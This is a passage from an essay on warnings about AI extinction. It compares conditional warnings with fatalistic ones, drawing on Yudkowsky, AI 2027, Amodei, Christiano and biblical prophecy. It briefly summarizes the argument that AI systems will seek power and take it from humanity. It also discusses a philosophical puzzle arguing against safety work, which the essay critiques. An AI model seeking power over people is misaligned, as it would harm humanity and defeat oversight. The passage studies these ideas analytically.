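Yudkowsky asks for much more. He wants an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down the biggest computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He considers an exemption for AI that works only on biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters at all. So the "we" in "if we go ahead" and the "anyone" in the book's title both include any government whose territory could host such a cluster, and a single determined holdout could be enough to cause the disaster.

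In *AI 2027*, a handful of executives and officials make the decision, and readers have no say in it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors still hoped the scenario would start a broad conversation about how to reach a better future.

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the US government. They wanted the ability to hit the brakes, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* puts it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

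Christiano thinks governments would have to coordinate, at home and internationally, to make the risk acceptable. But he believes AI companies can do a lot alone by improving their safeguards, slowing down where necessary and publishing evidence about the dangers. He joined the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. A commenter on his post quoted a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general that gives this committee the power to halt a model's release. Another commenter doubted that this power could prevent an extinction, arguing that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it inside the company.

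The one-sentence statement names nobody who should act. The 2025 call for a ban doesn't either, although only governments could enforce one.

### Does the speaker expect it to be met?

The pause letter is the most cheerful of the eight texts. Its signatories noted that society had already held back other technologies, such as human cloning, and invited everyone to enjoy "a long AI summer". None of the leading companies paused. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, so signing a petition is weak evidence of what a person expects or intends.

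Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and that humanity was not on track to be much better prepared. He wrote that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would hold each other and say that "a miracle happened". But he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when he heard that people outside the industry, on first learning of the danger, tended to suggest not building the technology. A year earlier, in his essay "Death with Dignity", he had sounded much closer to giving up. He and Soares end their book more hopefully, with a chapter called "Where There's Life, There's Hope".

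*AI 2027* comes closest to a flat prediction. Its introduction calls the scenario a best guess that aims for accuracy, "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say they hope the events will not happen. They first wrote the ending in which everyone dies, then the hopeful one, which they found harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, praises the scenario but considers only the first ending realistic and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the second.

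The same team later published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen. In it, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after years of work on alignment. Someone who had read only *AI 2027* could easily conclude that the team saw no good way out.

Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" disagreed about how urgent a slowdown was. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted tools to slow down AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would become necessary. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate one "to survive".

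Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the company could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

| Text | What people must do to escape | Who could do it | Does the speaker expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Pause, then build powerful AI only once they are confident it is safe | AI companies, or governments if companies fail | Sounds hopeful |
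| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Stop work on superhuman AI | Governments everywhere | Hardly at all |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Reduce the risk, by unstated means | Not stated | Not stated |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Slow down, and have some luck with alignment | A few executives and officials | Seems to think racing is likelier |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Not build superintelligence with present methods | Governments everywhere | Doubtful, with some hope |
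| Call for a ban, October 2025 | Wait for scientific agreement and public support | Governments, by implication | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Develop the means to slow down | The US government, with other countries | Signatories differ |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Improve alignment first | Companies in part, governments for the rest | Not on the present course |

Neither these texts nor Amodei's essays are fatalistic, though this is partly because of their genre. People who organize petitions or write books to change policy want readers to act, so they have to present extinction as preventable. Someone who thinks it is inevitable has less reason to organize a petition.

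### The same warning with a different p(doom)

A speaker's p(doom) can hide the warning she is giving, because it also reflects what she expects people to do. If she believes there will be no disaster unless someone builds superintelligence, her p(doom) is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance of disaster if they do.

| Speaker | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster if they do | p(doom) |
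|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Cora | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Ana and Ben would give the same conditional warning, that building superintelligence brings a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Ana's p(doom) is more than three times Ben's because she thinks people will build it and he thinks they probably won't. Ben and Cora would give a journalist the same p(doom), 27 per cent, although Cora thinks superintelligence would probably turn out well.

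The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to campaign. If a campaign could lower the chance of building by ten percentage points, it would cut the risk of disaster by nine points on Ana's and Ben's figures, but by only three on Cora's. So Ana has as much reason to join as Ben does, even though her p(doom) makes the campaign look hopeless.

A speaker's p(doom) can also fall without her learning anything new about AI. If Ana adopted Ben's view of politics, her p(doom) would drop from 85.5 to 27 per cent, and someone following the numbers might think she now considered superintelligence safer.

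While working on *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo had put odds on five broad plans the world might follow. He revised them the day the letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and Mowshowitz describes the new odds as substantially more optimistic that people will choose wisely. Kokotajlo said he was responding largely to that day's news, but also to other evidence from the previous two months. He learned little from the letter about how a superintelligence would behave, but he did learn how many people inside the companies might support slowing down.

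Christiano gives both a conditional warning and an overall estimate of the risk, which he puts at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. If "expect" in his warning means a chance of more than half, and all of the 15 per cent comes from the route he describes, then he must put the chance that people build superintelligence without better alignment in those three years at less than 30 per cent (0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3). He says the numbers only express his beliefs and give a rough idea of the size of the problem, so this calculation is an illustration, not his forecast. But it does explain how the same person can give a frightening conditional warning and a modest-looking percentage.

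Some people already state the condition when they give a probability of doom. Under the copy of Yudkowsky's TIME article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote "p(doom | business as usual)", meaning the probability of doom given business as usual. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone who put this figure above 99 per cent, as the commenter believed Yudkowsky did, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20 per cent. Disagreeing about this figure is more useful than disagreeing about p(doom), because both sides are estimating the outcome of the same course of action.

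### Critics who hear an apocalypse

Critics often summarize conditional warnings as flat predictions. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI*, both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This summary leaves out the "if" in the book's title and one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. Jeremiah's accusers likewise dropped the condition from his temple sermon. Yudkowsky and Soares do think superintelligence is likely to arrive unless governments act, so the summary is close to what they fear, but it omits the government action they are asking for.

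*Prophetic memory*, by Lagerkvist and colleagues, offers a fuller religious reading. It borrows the idea of implicit collective memory, meaning patterns that a society keeps using without noticing, to explain how secular speakers come to sound like biblical prophets. These speakers claim to see what is coming and to be the ones who can explain it, and the paper argues that the inherited pattern gives their words authority.

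The study's sample started with speakers who were prominent in the international press in 2023 and expanded from there to other tweets, books and interviews. The search looked for texts that combined AI with terms such as "apocalypse", "doomsday scenarios" and "end times", and the selection also relied on judgment about which texts were revealing. The study reads these texts closely, using methods from biblical scholarship and philosophy, and states that it does not try to cover everything. Such a search is likely to turn up texts that sound apocalyptic, so the study can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is among AI warnings.

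Treating prophecy and apocalypse together also obscures the difference between the examples. Within a few lines, the paper quotes Yudkowsky telling the Guardian that humanity's remaining time "looks more like five years than 50" and telling TIME that everyone will die "if we go ahead". The first is a forecast with no stated condition and the second is a conditional warning, but the paper uses both to illustrate a narrative of doom.

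They do recognize the conditional side of prophecy. A prophet's presence gave people hope, they write, because it meant "there was a chance to avert the catastrophe", or at least that some people might survive it. They see the same hope implied in the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI could extinguish consciousness "if we mishandle it". But averting a disaster, as Nineveh does, is different from enduring one, as the faithful do in Daniel.

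Harari's words have been compared with Jeremiah's vision of a ruined earth under dark heavens (Jeremiah 4:23–26). The comparison is a good one, and the surrounding verses make it more useful for telling prophecy from apocalypse. Nine verses earlier, Jeremiah begs Jerusalem to wash the evil from its heart so that it may be saved (4:14). Right after the vision, God says he will not destroy the land completely (4:27).

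They call these speakers messengers of the AI industry and, like Bender and Hanna, argue that talk of doom attracts investment. The argument fits Altman, who promised on Twitter in February 2022 that people could cure all diseases and colonize space, and signed the extinction statement fifteen months later, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to turn off the industry's computers.

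Harari denies being a prophet. The paper responds that Amos denied it too (Amos 7:14), and that people become prophets when others treat them as such. That may be true, but if the label applies to people whether they accept or refuse it, readers can learn little from it about the content of their warnings.

They end with three biblical marks of a false prophet: speaking for the wrong god, having no commission from the right one, and making predictions that do not come true. They conclude that true AI prophets will be known only once their predictions come true. This test works for unconditional predictions, but it would make Jonah a false prophet, because Nineveh survived after he said it would be destroyed.

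Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay from a programme of the Social Science Research Council, describes a different form, the typical story about the end of an age. People are disgusted with a corrupt world, a prophet warns of a cataclysm, and a time of trials leaves mainly the worthy alive. As in Lagerkvist and colleagues' account, the prophecy is a moral call to action, but here the action is to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning does not fit this story, because if they are right, superintelligence would kill everyone and nobody could prepare for it by being worthy.

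### What if nobody can meet the condition?

A critic could accept that these warnings are conditional and still think that some of the conditions are certain to be met. If the halt Yudkowsky calls for has to cover every country, and some country is certain to refuse and build it anyway, then "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" logically implies "everyone dies".

There are good reasons to expect AI companies and governments to refuse to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI companies increasingly agree that a slowdown may be needed, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Governments face the same problem. US Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, and when the columnist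 Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

However, the dilemma exists only if winning the race is worth something. A government that fully believes Yudkowsky can never gain by racing. If its rival builds superintelligence, everyone dies whether or not the government raced too. If the rival holds back, people survive only if the government does the same. Yudkowsky relies on this when he writes that the technology "can have no true owner" and calls people who talk of arms races fools.

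The dilemma returns if the government thinks the risk of extinction is one in ten, because it may prefer that risk to living under a rival's superintelligence. Whether the condition is empty therefore depends partly on how many people believe the warning, which the warning itself may change.

The record of past bans is mixed. The pause letter's examples, which include human cloning and the alteration of inherited human genes, show that countries can leave a technology alone, but no army or major industry depended on either. Biological weapons are a closer parallel, and one commenter cited the treaty against them in the argument over Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal. Most countries have kept to that treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. If Yudkowsky is right, the world could not survive one such violation of an AI ban. Large data centres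 are harder to hide than germ laboratories, which gives some support to his proposal to track chips.

A condition that is impossible to meet at first can also become possible later. If governments develop the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asked for, they will have an option they do not have now.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said in a joint statement that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and called on AI companies to agree on a framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

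The objection is weakest against Christiano, whose condition does not require everyone to stop. Better safeguards at one company may reduce the risk somewhat even if its rivals do nothing. The objection is much stronger against Yudkowsky, but it mostly shows that people are unlikely to meet his condition. Jeremiah's offer to Zedekiah was real even though Zedekiah refused it. Yudkowsky's warning would become fixed doom only if people could not meet his condition at all, and nobody has shown that.

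### Nobody relents

The comparison with Nineveh may seem to fail for a more basic reason. God could withdraw his own threat to the city, but nobody has threatened humanity with AI in that sense, so there is nobody to withdraw the threat, and whether the disaster happens depends only on causes.

Only changes to what people build, or whether they build it, would reduce the danger from superintelligence. Fasting and mourning helped Nineveh and King Ahab, but a superintelligence would not be made safer by its builders' remorse, prayers or good intentions. The disaster would not be a punishment either. Yudkowsky writes that the dead would include children who "did not do anything wrong".

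Warnings about AI also lack a guarantee that God gives in Jeremiah, where he says he will relent if a nation turns from its evil. Nobody can promise that halting AI development would prevent disaster, since terrorists might still use weaker AI to make a biological weapon, for example. But God loses patience with Judah, whereas no one can withdraw the chance to prevent an AI disaster while something would still prevent it.

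AI warnings can still count as prophetic, since some warnings in the Hebrew Bible also work through ordinary causes. Ezekiel's watchman warns his town of an approaching army that does not relent. Jeremiah presents his offer to Zedekiah as a message from God, but he describes how the Babylonians will treat the city if it surrenders and if it resists.

Zedekiah is a closer parallel to today's AI companies and governments than the king of Nineveh is. He told Jeremiah he was afraid to surrender because the Babylonians might hand him over to the Judeans who had already joined them, and that they would abuse him (38:19). Jeremiah assured him that this would not happen, but Zedekiah still did not surrender.

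## Fatalistic statements about AI

Yudkowsky's "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" sounds more fatalistic than any other well-known text about AI and extinction. He posted it on April Fools' Day 2022 on LessWrong, the forum he founded. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and that since survival was "unattainable", people who worked on AI risk should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

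At the end of the post, Yudkowsky imagined a reader asking whether the whole thing was an April Fools' joke, and teasingly agreed that it was. He later endorsed a colleague's explanation that only the title and that answer were jokes. His pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not given up.

### What "Death with Dignity" asks people to do

Yudkowsky worried that someone who thinks humanity's chance of survival is close to zero may see no reason to work on it, because doubling the chance still leaves it close to zero. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds*, a summary of the post, lists three responses. People can change their psychology, which is hard. They can persuade themselves that the chance is higher, which the summary calls "hope". Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposes, from humanity surviving to improving its log odds of survival. He calls those improvements "dignity".

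The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a project raises the chance of survival from *p* to *q*, its dignity, measured in bits, is

$$\log_2\frac{q}{1-q}-\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

One bit is a doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent gains about one bit, as does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. On this scale, work that looked futile seems as worthwhile as work that improves even odds.

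The log-odds scale doesn't change which of two projects is better for someone facing a given chance of survival, because the project that raises the log odds more also raises the probability more. It changes only how large the difference feels. Somebody choosing between AI and another cause should use ordinary probabilities, since moving from 50 to 67 per cent adds over 160 times as much chance of survival as moving from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

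Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a reading for a non-religious midwinter ceremony, reproduces some of Yudkowsky's examples. He thinks humanity would die with more dignity if somebody had warned the managers of the fatal AI project, even if they found reasonable-sounding excuses to go ahead. If nobody managed to warn them, he thinks it would still be better to have tried to produce a warning and failed because of a silly technical problem than never to have tried. Ezekiel's watchman also does his duty by sounding the alarm, whether or not anybody listens. Yudkowsky joked about how this would look on humanity's tombstone, but he measured dignity by the odds of survival, so a warning adds dignity because it might have worked.

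Yudkowsky was not a fatalist in this post. He thought a bad outcome was almost certain, but that people could make it slightly less likely by doing the right things, and he wanted them to do so. When he imagined a reader asking whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he answered, "Don't be ridiculous." But his opening summary called survival "unattainable," and a reader who stopped there could fairly have taken him for a fatalist.

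Jeffrey Ladish accepted the goal but found the slogan depressing. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed a phrase from card games, where "outs" are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player. Playing to them means assuming that one will come and preparing for it. Yudkowsky had warned against the similar practice of believing in a convenient miracle because everyone is dead without it. The two pieces of advice are compatible as long as people know which outcomes are possible.

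The Secular Solstice speech *Dying Outside Part 2*, about Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong about his terminal illness, helps distinguish pessimism from despair. It calls despair a failure of precision, because evidence should move a person's beliefs by exactly the right amount. By that standard, someone who has weighed the evidence and puts humanity's chances of survival at 1 per cent is not despairing unless she then rounds the figure down to zero and stops trying.

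### MIRI looks for another way out

In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", as MIRI recalled in a later strategy update. MIRI (2024) announced that its new top priority was broad public communication and policy change, though it kept some technical research going. It had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for long enough to find a safe way forward.

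Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book followed from this change. Its last chapter offers hope that doesn't depend on researchers solving alignment soon, because governments can ban anyone from building superintelligence in the meantime. When discussing its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said it had never tried anything like the book and its publicity before, and that it planned more unfamiliar work.

The despair of 2022 was mostly about solving the technical problem before somebody built the dangerous system. MIRI came to think that a political route to survival was somewhat more likely to succeed, and someone with almost no hope of solving the technical problem could still hope to avoid it.

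### The Idle Argument

In *On Fate*, written in 44 BCE, the Roman statesman Cicero records what Greek philosophers called the Idle Argument, because anybody who accepted it would do nothing at all. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
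3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

A modern version of the argument replaces the patient's recovery with humanity's survival and the doctor with a treaty on AI. Cicero points out that the argument can be made without the word "fate", by supposing that either "you will recover" or "you will not recover" has been true from all eternity. Someone who rejects fate could still reason that either "humanity will survive AI" or "humanity will not survive AI" is already true, and that campaigning is therefore a waste of time.

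Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BCE, believed in fate but rejected the conclusion. He objected to the words "whether or not". He said that some events are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other events, which he called co-fated, happen only together with something else. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, nobody can add "whether or not he has an opponent". A patient's recovery may be co-fated with calling the doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

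The first premise is ambiguous, which is why it sounds convincing. It may mean only that a patient who is going to recover is going to recover, whichever choice he in fact makes. That is true but gives him no reason not to call the doctor. Or it may mean that he would recover even if he didn't call. The conclusion follows only from the second meaning, which doesn't follow from anything about fate.

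Even if it is already settled that humanity will survive AI, the reason may be that campaigners will persuade governments to sign a treaty. Campaigners who stay at home because they think survival is settled anyway overlook that their own work may be part of what settles it. Extinction could likewise be settled partly because people believe it is and so don't try to prevent it.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't show that effort will succeed. Some diseases kill the patient whatever the doctor does, and extinction by AI could likewise be fixed whatever people do, like Socrates' death, rather than depend on what they do, like Milo's match. But a fatalist would need a specific reason to think that every course open to humanity leads to extinction, and the claim that the future is already settled doesn't provide one. People who call the building of AI inevitable usually give specific reasons.

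### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps when people learned to control fire. He said that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them not to.

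A developer who says "someone else will build it" is fatalistic about what his own refusal would achieve, not about what humanity could do. He may well be right that one company's refusal wouldn't prevent it from being built, but it doesn't follow that developers couldn't all stop. When ten soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner, each can truthfully say that the man would have died without his bullet, but the prisoner would have lived if all ten had lowered their rifles.

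AI companies also differ from soldiers under orders, because what each company does depends partly on what it expects the others to do. If five companies race only because each expects the other four to race, each is right about its rivals but would be wrong to conclude that nothing could have stopped the technology. Companies in this position need a common rule, which is roughly what the AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted Washington to make possible. According to Nolan, the signers included senior executives, so even some of the people directing AI development thought governments could change its pace.

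The argument about authoritarian states is harder to answer, since no common rule binds them. But it is a prediction about what governments will agree to, and such predictions can change quickly. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", and proposed that the United States try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind. Both had more to do with the danger than with the difficulty of stopping. He didn't reverse himself completely, since in January he had already allowed for a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. But within eight months, the option he had called untenable became his main proposal.

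### A future already written

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, go further than Amodei. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025) they say that the course of civilization "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives that nobody can avoid. They compare humanity to a "roaring stream" flowing into a valley rather than to a ship's captain. Their evidence includes inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and distant societies that developed in similar ways. They think people can still affect the timing, since a company can hasten the automation of work or wait for others to do it.

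Economic incentives work through people's decisions, so this is a kind of determinism. It becomes fatalism, at least for individuals, when the founders add that somebody else will always respond to the same incentives. Independent inventions are good evidence for this. If Alexander Graham Bell had never lived, people would still have had telephones. But such cases show only that no single inventor was necessary, not that a society couldn't have regulated or refused an invention. Governments also create many of the incentives that companies respond to, through laws, taxes and purchases.

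MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* argues that household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning natural gas because of the electricity industry's influence, not because electricity was bound to win. Households would probably have had refrigerators either way, but the kind they got depended on who had influence at the time. The article also suggests why claims of inevitability are popular. Forecasters, like ancient seers, can charge for special knowledge of the future, and their audience is comforted by thinking it is already decided.

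*Human agency at stake*, a reply to another essay on the course of technology, argues that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability is not what limits human agency.

Mechanize's founders have an obvious interest in their conclusion, because a company that automates jobs bears less blame if somebody else would have automated them anyway. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to ask for evidence about AI in particular, since many inventions that now seem inevitable could have taken another form.

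### The climber who is certain to fall

Some philosophers have also argued from a disaster they treat as certain. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask readers to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because a fall from four feet will break a few bones and a fall from higher up will kill her.

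They think AI safety work may be like the chalk. The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the first premise doesn't mean that humanity will die out. They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject.

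In an invented example, the first failure would kill 20,000 people without a safety measure and two million with it, because AI would be stronger by then. If failure is certain either way, the measure causes 1.98 million more deaths. If the measure might prevent failure altogether, it reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of failure below 1 per cent, since 1 per cent of two million is 20,000. So doubting the first premise doesn't immediately defeat the argument, because safety has to be nearly perfect when the damage grows steeply.

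Cappelen and colleagues doubt that near-perfect AI safety can be achieved. They argue that it requires ever greater precision, while harm can happen without any, and that safety measures depend on fallible people and machines. Even if AI improved defence as fast as attack, the balance would fluctuate, so attack would eventually get ahead for long enough to cause a disaster.

The argument isn't fatalistic, even though it treats the fall as certain. If people's choices made no difference, there would be no reason to withhold the chalk. The philosophers treat a disaster as inevitable but think people can change its size. They also consider somebody who is sure that AI will destroy humanity whatever anyone does, and reply that such certainty is implausible because a superintelligence might ignore us, as people ignore ants.

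One weakness of their argument is that the people watching the climber may give her chalk or refuse it, but nobody persuades her to climb down. The fall is certain only if she keeps climbing, so the first premise assumes that AI development will continue. Cappelen and colleagues do list a decision not to build very powerful AI among the replies that need more study, and they mention a ban on some research as one possible policy.

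The other weakness is that a fall ends the climb, whereas an AI disaster that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. If companies kept developing AI afterwards, withholding safety measures would only have added an early disaster to the later one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who will blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack then kills 30,000 people rather than 2,000. They accept this but answer that a disaster in the village might prompt better protection for the town.

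So withholding safety measures makes sense only if small disasters teach people to stop or take more care. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that they can, since Amodei says it helped change his mind. But it is also evidence against sabotaging safety, because he learned from it without anyone being hurt, let alone 10,000 people dying.

### Is belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling?

Amodei rejected fatalism about extinction as firmly as he accepted the inevitability of AI. In the January essay he called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". He used the word "doomerism" for this belief and also, more broadly, for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In a footnote he added that prophecies of doom and of salvation are both unhelpful for dealing with the real world. By "prophecy" he evidently meant announcing a settled future, unlike Jonah's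 kind of prophecy, which was helpful in Nineveh.

His two charges support each other. If believing in doom helps bring it about, because people who believe in it stop trying to prevent it, then doom depends on what people believe and do and is not inevitable.

The same reasoning applies to his claim that nobody could substantially slow AI. A company that believes its rivals will never slow down has little reason to slow down itself, and when it keeps racing, its rivals have more reason to believe the same about it. The claim could have been true at the time partly because people believed it.

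The people Amodei would call doomers mostly answer that they don't hold the belief he attacks. In his account, they argue that AI systems trained to reach many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of those goals, and will eventually take it from humanity. Amodei objects that this assumes an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency, when real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing. He therefore denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

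A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's reply objected that the pessimists had carefully argued for what Amodei calls a hidden assumption. That dispute is about what AI would do if people built it, so others can judge it without settling whether doom is inevitable. Yudkowsky's warning is conditional on people building it, and he has spent years asking governments to prevent that.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei tries to occupy a sensible middle ground by dismissing anyone who speaks too plainly, and calls this "asymmetric bothsidesism". He has a point about the effect, since a reader of the January essay could easily conclude that people who call for a halt to AI believe nothing can be done, when they are calling for drastic action.

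They also dispute how much is impossible. In November Amodei still called a pause infeasible. Lifland (2026), a co-author of *AI 2027*, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume American development only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

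Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in America alone would not be enough. If that is right, calling an international deal infeasible comes close to saying that nobody can make AI safe. Lifland's plan calls for negotiating to find out whether a deal is feasible, and includes instructions in case it is not.

### Building may be inevitable when disaster is not

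Amodei thought in January that powerful AI would arrive whatever any company or country did, and that whether humanity survived would depend on its "character" and "determination". He compared this period to adolescence, which nobody can prevent, although people come through it very differently. 4 Ezra likewise presents the end of the age as fixed but each person's fate as open.

The speakers divide as follows on whether people will build superintelligence and what will happen if they do:

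| Speaker | Will people build it? | What will happen if they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Almost certainly | It depends on how people build and govern it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Probably, but governments could prevent it | Everyone dies, if builders use anything like present methods |
| Cappelen and colleagues' argument | Yes, by assumption | A disaster, whose size depends on what people do |
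| A fatalist about extinction | Yes, whatever anyone does | Everyone dies, however people build it |

Amodei and Yudkowsky each see one way to avoid disaster. Amodei sees little chance of preventing the technology but thinks people can build it safely, while Yudkowsky sees almost no chance of building it safely soon but thinks people can refuse to build it.

The public hears both men, often in the same week's news. Amodei claimed in January that nobody can stop AI, and Yudkowsky claims that AI built with present methods will kill everyone. Somebody who believes both claims will conclude that extinction is certain, though neither man believes it is.

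## Warnings meant to prevent what they predict

A self-defeating warning prevents the event it announces if people heed it, which can make the person who gave it look foolish. Jonah announced that Nineveh would be destroyed, but the city repented and survived. It isn't obvious whether his announcement was false, or whether it would matter if it was.

The literary critic Eagleton (1988), in *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah*, concluded that "all good prophets are false prophets". A threat like Jonah's sounds like a description of the future, but the prophet makes it to bring about a different one. His prediction therefore comes true only if he fails, as when everyone ignores him.

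In Eagleton's comic reading, Jonah ran away because he thought the trip was pointless. God already knew whether Nineveh would fall, so a warning could make no difference. This is the Idle Argument again, and it fails for the same reason, since God might know that Jonah's warning will save the city. Jonah also had a better reason, since he suspected that God was too soft-hearted to destroy anybody and would have spared Nineveh anyway. Eagleton points out that Jonah can never find out whether his warning saved the city.

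Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, defended people in Jonah's position. He held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, so people should give gloomy forecasts more weight than cheerful ones when a technology puts it at stake. He thought it very unjust to mock the "alarmists" if the disaster doesn't happen, because they gave the warning to prevent it. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he wrote. The "may" is important, since alarmists have no such merit if there was never any danger.

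Eagleton and Jonas agree that a successful prophet of doom makes a false forecast, and Jonas adds that the prophet can be proud of it. But perhaps the prophet could have made a true forecast that worked just as well. Social scientists have studied the general problem, which arises whenever people react to a prediction about themselves.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton listed reasons why people's actions have unforeseen results. One was that somebody had made a prediction public, as Mica (2015) notes in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. Merton's example was Marx, who predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread this prediction, workers formed unions, and the unions slowed the trend. If Merton was right, a prediction that Buber classed as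 apocalyptic worked partly as a warning.

Merton called a warning that prevents what it predicts a suicidal prophecy. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the opposite case, in which a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Afterwards they take the failure as proof that the rumour was true all along, overlooking that they caused it. People who heed a warning can make the reverse mistake and conclude from the absence of a disaster they prevented that there was never any danger, which is how Jonas's alarmists come to be mocked.

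Some economists concluded that no public forecast of human affairs could be accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this view to Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change people's behavior and so make itself wrong. His example was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, but if Moriarty expects that too, Holmes should stay on, and so on without end. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a more everyday example, in which a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers then fill it.

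### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that Morgenstern was too pessimistic. Voters may flock to a candidate who leads in the polls or rally to one who trails. Simon argued that a pollster who knows how voters will react can publish a figure that already accounts for their reaction and so comes true.

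Let *a* be the probability that a forecaster announces, and let $R(a)$ be the true probability once people have reacted. An accurate announcement is a number $a^*$ for which

$$R(a^*) = a^*$$

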